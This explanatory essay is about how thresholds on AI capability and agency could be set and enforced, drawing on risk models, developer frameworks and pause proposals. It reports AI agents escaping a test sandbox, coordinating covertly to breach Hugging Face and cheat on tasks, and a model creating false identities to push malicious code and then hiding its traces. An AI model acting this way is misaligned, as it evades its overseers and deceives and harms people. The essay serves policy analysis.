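# Capability and agency thresholds for advanced AI: how law, economic incentives and scientific consensus could govern crossing them

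## What is a threshold that requires scientific oversight, and why is it proposed?

In artificial intelligence (AI) regulation, a threshold is the level of some measured property of a system at which a rule starts to apply. Existing laws use thresholds to decide which developers must test their systems and report on them. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want a stricter rule, under which nobody may develop AI beyond a certain level of capability or agency until scientists have judged that going further is safe. This rule remains a proposal, and an American bill to enact it, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, was still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

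### Models, agents and superintelligence

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the outputs fit a huge body of examples or earn high scores on practice tasks. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not program each ability directly, so they learn what a new model can do mainly through tests called evaluations.

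Engineers measure the arithmetic used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, would take about 116 days on a supercomputer that performed a billion billion operations every second. Developers can calculate this total, called training compute, before they start, but they discover the model's capabilities only afterwards. That makes training compute attractive as an easily measured proxy for capabilities, which are hard to measure.

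A system's capability is what it can do when testers get the best out of it, even if it usually performs worse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes capabilities, the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, from propensities, the behaviours it tends to display in real use. A model that can write working attack software but refuses nearly every request for it has the capability without the propensity. Since a determined user may find a way around the refusals, a cautious regulator will look at the capability.

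Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over time and acts without step-by-step human direction. A model that answers one question about a faulty program shows little agency. If an engineer connects the same model to a computer and leaves it for several hours to find the fault, write a repair and install it, the model is working as an agent. Capability and agency can therefore rise separately, and a rule may set a level for either. Autonomy is the part of agency that concerns acting without human approval or intervention. An agent that must ask before installing the repair has less autonomy than one that can install it without asking.

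A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that would exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. Definitions vary, and the differences matter when someone tries to write a rule based on one of them.

### The parts of a threshold rule

Any threshold rule has five parts: the property measured, the level that triggers the rule, the consequence of reaching it, the body that judges, and the condition for going further.

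Drug approval in the United States has all five parts. The property is the company's intended use for its product. The level is low because the rule covers any new substance meant to treat disease. The consequence is that the company may not sell the substance and must apply before testing it on people. The judge is the Food and Drug Administration, a government agency with its own scientific staff. The condition for going further is evidence from controlled trials that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

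The comparison with drug regulation fails in two ways. Drug law can set a low threshold because almost every new medicine deserves scrutiny, but most software does not, so a rule for AI needs a threshold that separates the few dangerous systems from the many harmless ones. Drug trials also begin with a few dozen volunteers, which limits the harm from early mistakes. The proposals are partly about whether anyone could test a system more capable than its testers in such gradual steps.

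Basing AI thresholds on capability is a compromise, because regulators care about risk but capability is easier to evaluate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. A model that helps chemists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. The paper describes capability thresholds as capabilities, fixed in advance, at which developers or regulators consider extra safety measures necessary.

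### From a research problem to a public demand

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines 29 research directions for their bearing on human extinction. One of them, "capacity oversight criteria", is an early version of the idea. It is about what resources a research group would need to build a "prepotent" system, meaning one that could achieve competitive dominance over humanity as a whole. Regulators who knew this could require groups with those resources to register and submit to audits. Various American farm regulations similarly apply only once a farm passes a set level of production, land area or fuel storage, and Critch and Krueger suggested treating large amounts of data, communication bandwidth or processing power the same way. Society would at some point have to sort computing activities into four classes: those that are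 obviously safe, those that need precautions by the developers themselves, those that need oversight by a third-party regulator, and those that nobody may carry out under any conditions.

Critch and Krueger offered this as a research problem, and a hard one, because the obvious experiment would be to build prepotent systems and see what happens. They proposed starting with games instead, measuring how speed, memory and parallel processing help a system beat humans or other programs, and working towards a theory that predicts dominance without a contest. They warned that experiments on dominance might select for systems that are good at it, and that malicious groups could learn from published criteria what to acquire. Developers might also gather computing power just short of the trigger, much as drivers tend to travel at or near the speed limit, so Critch and Krueger advised regulators to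 set the criteria with that in mind. They also argued that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. If they are right, a threshold set at superintelligence may be too high.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly.

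The letter was incomplete as a threshold rule because it set the level at GPT-4 without specifying how to measure whether a system was "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute suggested using the computation in a training run as a proxy. The protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the signatories designated nobody to decide whether they did. The demand was also narrower than its critics sometimes assumed. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on the market. None of the major companies paused. O'Brien (2025) recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

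The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, sets no fixed duration. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once there was a "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported going ahead. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Although the statement is worded as a prohibition, Russell's reading highlights that development may resume once someone has shown that it is safe, and that until then the burden of proof lies with those who want to proceed.

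The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The economist Daron Acemoğlu, the physicist Frank Wilczek, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan also signed. Political and military signatories include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Evangelical leaders signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories and describes the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute reports 71,390 signatures on the Statement's own site, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but 134,015 on its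 main website.

The range of signatories is better evidence for the second condition than for the first. Admirals, actors and clergy have no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would be controllable, and the scientists who signed were asking for a consensus to come before development. The institute also released a national poll of public opinion with the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the poll wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If he got that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, his conclusion does not follow, because a respondent can reject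 unregulated development and still want superintelligence under regulation.

The Statement also leaves the level uncertain. Its preamble describes systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system could meet Hardin's definition well before it fit the preamble's description. The Statement also doesn't designate a body to declare the consensus.

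### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that an evaluation of its models had led to a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), the models escaped an environment that OpenAI had considered highly isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to achieve the test's goal. Researchers from the non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research then spent six days examining a limited set of OpenAI's records. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports their finding that about 1,200 agents, which were not supposed to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a covert message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents had received impossible tasks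 and used the board to work out ways of cheating, such as finding the answers on another company's server. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also accessed external networks during internal evaluations, in what seem to have been smaller incidents.

The breaches happened inside the developers' own testing programmes, so a rule that took effect only when a company released a model to the public would have come too late to prevent them. This supports attaching consequences to training and testing as well as to sale, though it offers weaker support for drawing the line at the most advanced models. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Geo News that technology available well outside the leading laboratories could carry out such breaches, and that his own company's agents had already produced similar results. US Representative Greg Casar responded by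 calling for mandatory independent testing and incident disclosure. By September there were bills to ban superintelligence in Washington and London. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connected them with growing fears of systems escaping human control.

### The main disagreement

The law usually deals with dangerous products after they injure someone. A court awards compensation, and the manufacturer or the legislature corrects the fault. Supporters of a prohibition point out that this assumes people can still make corrections after the first serious failure. A system that had escaped human control and could resist attempts to stop it might make that impossible, so the rule has to take effect before the harm, when the evidence is bound to be incomplete. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, said in Hardin's collection of signatories'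 comments that nobody should release such a technology until developers and their funders *know* it cannot escape human control. Bengio added that the matter is urgent because frontier systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years.

Opponents object that this punishes conduct that has hurt nobody. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection to the American bill, arguing that by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. According to The Standard, other critics warn that a slowdown would weaken the United States against its competitors. Critics of the 2023 letter, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, thought it amplified a science-fiction future and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Delay can also do irreversible harm,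 because patients may die waiting for a treatment that an advanced system would have helped find five years sooner.

Supporters reply that they want to keep the useful systems. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, contrasts powerful tools for science and medicine, which he says many people want, with smarter-than-human AI designed to replace people. This reply works only if a rule can separate the two, which is harder to assume after the incidents of 2026. The agent in OpenAI's tests was dangerous because it could work for hours on a difficult problem, use tools and find its way around obstacles, and a software company would value it for the same reasons. A rule would also need a limit, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities a system would need to cause a loss of human control, or on the critical level of any of them.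 Supporters can treat this uncertainty as a reason to stop early, while opponents can use it to question whether anyone knows where to set the threshold.

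## How can a dangerous level of capability be defined?

A regulator could start from the harm that people want to prevent and work back to the model capability that would make it too likely. It would first set a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, for example to a one-in-a-million chance per year that terrorists kill a thousand people with a biological weapon. It would then set a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do, such as guiding a biology student through the production of a known pathogen.

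In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set a capability threshold, and then base most of their decisions on the capability threshold. A company that sets capability thresholds without first choosing a risk threshold may restrict a harmless capability or overlook a harmful one. It may also tolerate far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because it has no common unit, such as expected deaths, for comparing them. Choosing the risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company that has already paid for a model to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. In 2024, developers seemed to consider mainly whether a capability *could* cause a catastrophe and to pay little attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set this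 way can be too strict, since attackers might not have access to the model.

Older industries use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once per billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public may not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

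To turn such a figure into a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, which describes the ways an ability could lead to harm. It can then look for the level of ability at which the estimated harm exceeds the limit.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody carries out a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon. Each year 100 people seriously attempt one, and without AI each has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of success. Multiplying these two numbers gives a yearly probability of about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the government will accept.

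Now suppose that all 100 attackers obtain the same AI model. The yearly probability reaches the government's limit when each attacker's chance of success has risen to 1 in 100,000. The model can therefore make an attacker up to ten times as likely to succeed, and the capability threshold belongs at that point. Researchers call this improvement "uplift". As long as the probabilities are small, the rule is:

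greatest acceptable uplift = accepted yearly probability ÷ (number of attackers × chance of success without AI)

The threshold depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If there were 1,000 attackers instead of 100, the yearly probability would already reach the accepted 1 in 1,000 without AI, so the government could accept no uplift from the model. If there were only 10, it could accept a hundredfold uplift. A tenfold change in the accepted probability, or in the chance of success without AI, would also move the threshold tenfold.

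Safeguards also raise the threshold. If refusals and identity checks kept 90 of the 100 attackers from using the model, the other ten could each become about 91 times as likely to succeed before the total reached the limit. But this higher threshold applies only while the developer controls the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. For a model released that way, the threshold would return to a tenfold uplift.

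Testers have to measure uplift through tasks because they can't observe real terrorists using a model. One way is to divide a biological attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If an attacker has a 6.3% chance of completing each stage, and the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is about one in a million. A model would increase that chance tenfold if it raised the chance at every stage to 10%, or if it raised the chance at one stage to 63% and gave no help with the others. A company that tested only for a large improvement at one stage would therefore miss a model that provided the same overall uplift through small improvements at every stage.

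### Why risk estimates should not decide alone

The government in the example simply chose its accepted probability, but real regulators have mostly copied theirs from other industries, whose figures differ. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and her colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Even the British figure would be useless in the example, because the risk without AI is already 100 times higher.

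A regulator can avoid that problem by counting only the increase in risk that AI causes, known as marginal risk. Koessler and her colleagues usually prefer this approach where AI worsens an existing danger. But if the regulator allowed an increase of 1 in a million per year, spread across 100 attackers, a model could raise each attacker's chance of success by only 1%. It is hard to imagine a test that could detect such a small effect.

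Marginal risk also has to be measured against a baseline, which might or might not include the developer's earlier models and those of its competitors. If every company includes its rivals' expected models in the baseline, each can argue that its own model adds little risk, and all of them may act recklessly because they expect the others to.

The inputs are hard to estimate even after everyone has agreed on the limit. There have been few incidents to learn from, so forecasters rely on theoretical models and expert judgement, which are poor guides to rare catastrophes. The relevant knowledge is also split between AI companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on how many attackers there are and how competent they are. A company estimating the number of attackers, 100 in the example, would be guessing at a figure that only the security services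 might know.

It would also have a reason to guess low. Lowering the estimate from 1,000 attackers to 10 would change the result from permitting no help to permitting a hundredfold uplift, and the calculation would look equally rigorous either way. Regulators could check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors. They could also have a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to skew the total.

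Some of the disagreement is about values. Someone has to decide how much scientific progress would justify an additional risk of death, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Maritime regulators compare the risk of their industry with its economic benefit, which they estimate from company revenues. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, because a fundamental scientific discovery may help many people who never pay the developer.

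For these reasons, Koessler and her colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the risk threshold might oblige a company to carry out more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the project. The capability threshold would remain the main trigger, because capability is easier to evaluate than risk.

A capability threshold derived from a bad estimate will be in the wrong place, but the derivation is still useful because it lets other people challenge the assumptions. If an intelligence agency thinks 100 attackers is far too low, it can say so, and everyone can see how far the threshold should move. They can't do this when a company announces only that a model must not give "significant" help, because that standard contains no number to correct.

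### The levels that developers use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could create unprecedented new ones. In the table, a zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defences.

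| Danger | A model is High if it... | A model is Critical if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use connected equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
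| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | develops, with no human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months |

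None of these definitions includes a probability, so an outsider cannot tell how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept when it wrote them. Words such as "meaningful" and "many" also leave the company much discretion. However, the fixed comparison with 2021 solves one problem with marginal risk. If OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any model crossing the threshold.

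Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, much like OpenAI's division between High and Critical. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI, which is lower than the fivefold speed that OpenAI treats as Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Toh and Jain note that crossing a threshold in any of the three companies' frameworks triggers stronger controls on security and deployment.

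At OpenAI, a High model needs security controls during development and safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. Another critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, questioned whether the High level for cybersecurity was too high and how quickly a model might go from High to Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it reached Critical less than seven months later.

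### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training and evaluation. Acting on suspicion was prudent because a company that waits for proof may keep running a dangerous model in poorly protected systems while it gathers evidence.

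OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the suspicion a formal finding on 1 September. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or plan and carry out novel attacks when given a broad goal. OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks.

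OpenAI questioned that score because it suspected that Astra had seen many of the flaws in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and got in through that. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

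The company's experts then set Astra to work on widely used software, including a web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but did not give it ideas or direct its research. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's protective enclosure, although the experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. It also found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system in no more than 12 hours.

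The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. A sceptic could argue that the evidence did not show Astra could defeat "many" hardened systems, especially as OpenAI and Irregular may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, but a company under more commercial pressure could have used the same wording to reach the opposite conclusion.

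Some of the slowdown that summer had a separate cause. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had already suspended some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was also on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra were waiting for more secure computer systems. Under the new monitoring rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

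The company continued some training and testing of Astra during these weeks under the new controls. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done that.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the formal designation and 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Everyone else received a version with stronger refusals and automatic monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

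The Critical level therefore set conditions for proceeding. Koessler and her colleagues understand capability thresholds in general this way, with a company free to go ahead if its model is below the threshold, or if the model is above it and the safeguards are adequate. A prohibition of the kind proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would have scientists outside the company judge whether the safeguards are adequate. In Astra's case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that the model had crossed it, and approved the safeguards.

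The company has tightened its procedures since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review required before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. OpenAI now prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

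### Single dangers and general ability

OpenAI sets a capability threshold for a danger only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the capabilities involved. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude dangers that nobody has foreseen, because nobody can describe the route to harm. They also exclude slow damage that society could in principle repair.

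The list also changes with the company's priorities. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through other policies, such as restrictions on using its products for political campaigning. It put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards into a separate category for further research, without High or Critical levels.

The attack on Hugging Face involved both long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards. None of the models that took part had OpenAI's Critical designation, which OpenAI first gave to Astra, a model that was not involved. OpenAI had recognised that such behaviour might become a problem, but it had not defined how much of it would trigger a halt.

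The alternative is a threshold for general ability, such as matching humans across most domains. The rule takes effect once a system reaches a set level in enough domains, so nobody has to predict which skill will cause a catastrophe. Such a threshold is attractive for superintelligence because people are least likely to foresee what a system will do when it is better than they are at most kinds of thinking.

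But breadth is a poor guide to danger in less capable systems. For example, a rule might restrict any system that matches human experts in more than half of 100 tested domains. It would restrict a system that excelled at 60 harmless subjects, such as translation and tax law, but not one that excelled only at virology and computer intrusion. Critch and Krueger's warning that AI could cause human extinction without becoming fully general applies to the second system.

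A system's capabilities can be uneven. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. An average of the three ratings would hide these differences, and it would fall if OpenAI added a fourth subject in which Astra was weak, even though Astra would be just as good at breaking into computers. General tests can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best systems, or they can appear in training data.

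Toh and Jain would avoid the averaging problem by placing each system in the highest tier that any one of their criteria indicates, so that weakness in other fields could not offset strength in one dangerous field. They would rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, rather than general benchmarks, to decide which systems count as frontier AI and need the tightest access controls. They also want a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any conditions.

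A regulator could instead use general ability to choose which systems to examine and specific dangers to decide which to restrict. The translator and tax adviser would then go on sale after some extra testing. The virologist would still go unexamined unless the regulator also examined narrow systems in dangerous fields. If a system outperformed its examiners at almost everything, a clean result on every known danger would be weak evidence of safety. Supporters of a prohibition therefore want an upper limit on general ability, even if specific thresholds work well for less capable systems.

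## How can agency be defined and limited?

A limit on general ability would apply equally to a system that only answers questions and to one that acts on its own answers. Some researchers would rather limit how far a system can act on its own. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its task, but it does nothing until somebody gives it a protein. A share-trading bot may process only prices, yet it can buy and sell for days without human approval. A capability test would rank AlphaFold far above the bot, although only the bot could bankrupt its owner in that time.

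Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They argue that it is dangerous because nobody knows how to set an agent's goals in a way that rules out unwanted behaviour. If developers word a goal ambiguously, the agent may fulfil the wording but not the intention. The agent may also learn a goal that leads it to behave correctly in every test but wrongly afterwards. Either mistake becomes more serious because steps such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources help with almost any goal.

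*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several false identities and tried to talk a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence, and a single incident can't show how common such behaviour is. But without access to tools, the model could only have described these steps.

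### A measure taken from inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure agency directly. They are concerned with agents built on large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly from text, and they divide agency into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps to its own preferences, whatever the task requires.
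- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first attempts fail.

Boddy and Joseph chose these dimensions because they appear most often in the literature, which ranges from biology to law. They don't claim the list is complete.

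Most tests of agents record whether the agent finished its task. This mixes agency with skill, since an agent may fail because it gave up or because it wasn't good enough. Boddy and Joseph would instead look inside the model, at the long list of numbers that each layer reads and updates as the model works. Researchers would write scenarios that show either a lot of persistence or very little, then train a simple formula, called a probe, to distinguish the two using only those numbers. The probe would then score the model's persistence.

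They would use the same method to control the model. A second probe would supply a direction, meaning a pattern of changes to the numbers that makes the model more or less persistent. An operator would choose a target between −1 and 1 on a slider, and software would adjust the numbers until the score reached the target:

new internal state = old internal state + strength × direction

Nobody has shown that this works for agency. Boddy and Joseph report no experiment of their own and acknowledge that their approach needs testing. They rely on a 2024 experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find and change a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Persistence is probably harder to find than a user's age, because it shows only over many steps and there is no simple fact to check it against. The software might also lower the score without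 changing the behaviour, because it corrects only the score.

Boddy and Joseph want regulators to require tests of high-risk agents before release and to set different limits for different industries. For example, an agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, which they think would make it reliable. The attack on Hugging Face makes this choice questionable, because persistence in getting around obstacles was much of the problem there.

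They also propose a hard ceiling on agency, above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. They compare it to emission standards and limits on nuclear material, but they don't suggest a level or explain how to combine the three scores. Regulators can measure emissions in grams, but the unit on an agency slider would depend on how much scores vary across a chosen set of test scenarios. A regulator who changed the scenarios could therefore move the ceiling without meaning to.

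### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) of the Future of Life Institute includes agency as well as capability by using the letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems strong in all three.

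A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general. By these definitions, AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, a self-driving car is strong in autonomy but not in generality, and GPT-4 is strong only in generality.

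Aguirre's proposed rules become stricter with each strong property. A developer could freely train a system with one strong property, but might need approval to deploy it. With two, the developer would have to register before training, then pass independent audits and get approval for a safety case before deployment. With all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began. Deployment would require a guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level, and a shutdown switch that nobody could remove. A separate cap on computing power would prohibit the largest systems.

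Counting properties is simple, but it treats them as equally dangerous. An expert virology system that only answered questions would have one strong property, the same number as a self-driving car. Aguirre acknowledges that the virology system should probably go in a higher tier.

The properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre points out that an agent must get each step right about 97% of the time to have an even chance of completing a 20-step task. At 97%, the chance of a flawless run falls to half after about 23 steps, and at 99.7%, after about 230. An improvement of less than three percentage points, which might look minor on a capability test, would therefore let the agent work unattended for ten times as long. This also complicates the view of Boddy and Joseph, who treat agency as independent of intelligence.

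### Levels and kinds of agency

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, rates the whole product instead of the model inside it. Its five levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how the agent acts, and how much access the agent has to outside tools and websites. Agents at Levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under substantial supervision. At Levels 3 and 4, the system makes more decisions, but the developer can build in control points, such as approval for plans or payments. A Level 5 agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention.

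The idea comes from British law on self-driving vehicles, which makes manufacturers more responsible as the vehicle takes over from the driver. Steering and braking are easy to identify, but Interface concedes that it has no equally clear way to tell when somebody is in control of a software agent.

Fourie's typology classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or group, and human or non-human. Of the eight resulting combinations, Fourie considers three conventional, three contested and two controversial. A corporation is a conventional case because courts already treat it as a legal agent that can make contracts and be sued. A single AI system acting as a legal agent would be controversial. The typology could help a court that cannot trace an action to any particular person, but a regulator could not use it to set a limit, because a harmless program and a dangerous one can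 belong to the same category.

How a law defines agency can decide whether it applies to anything. Fourie describes a school of thought that ties agency to the biological organisation of living things, and philosophers using its criteria have concluded that current language models are not agents. If a statute restricted "agents" without defining the word, companies could make that argument in court.

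### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose a software company leaves an agent running overnight. At 6 p.m. an engineer tells it to fix every failing test in a large program by morning. The agent can change the code, search the web and spend up to $500 on extra computing, and nobody will check on it until 9 a.m. It runs on a general model that programs competently but not as well as an expert, and it follows whatever style the engineer asks for.

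On Boddy and Joseph's sliders, the agent might score 0.8 for independence, 0.7 for persistence and −0.6 for rigidity. Its average of 0.3 would pass a ceiling of 0.5, but if the ceiling applied to each dimension separately, the agent would fail on independence and persistence. In Aguirre's terms, it is strong in autonomy and generality but not in intelligence. Interface would probably put it at Level 4 or 5. It fits Fourie's typology only if the law gives it the power to act in its own right, as an individual, legal, non-human agent.

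The three scales of degree disagree most when the company changes something:

| Change | Boddy and Joseph | Aguirre | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve every payment | No change, because the model is the same | No change, because the company could easily remove the check | Level 4 at most |
| An expert-level model replaces the old one | Depends on the new model's scores | Rises from two strong properties to three | No change, because the permissions are the same |
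| Engineers adjust the model to ask whenever it is unsure | Independence falls | No change if they could easily reverse the adjustment | May fall, because the user makes more decisions |

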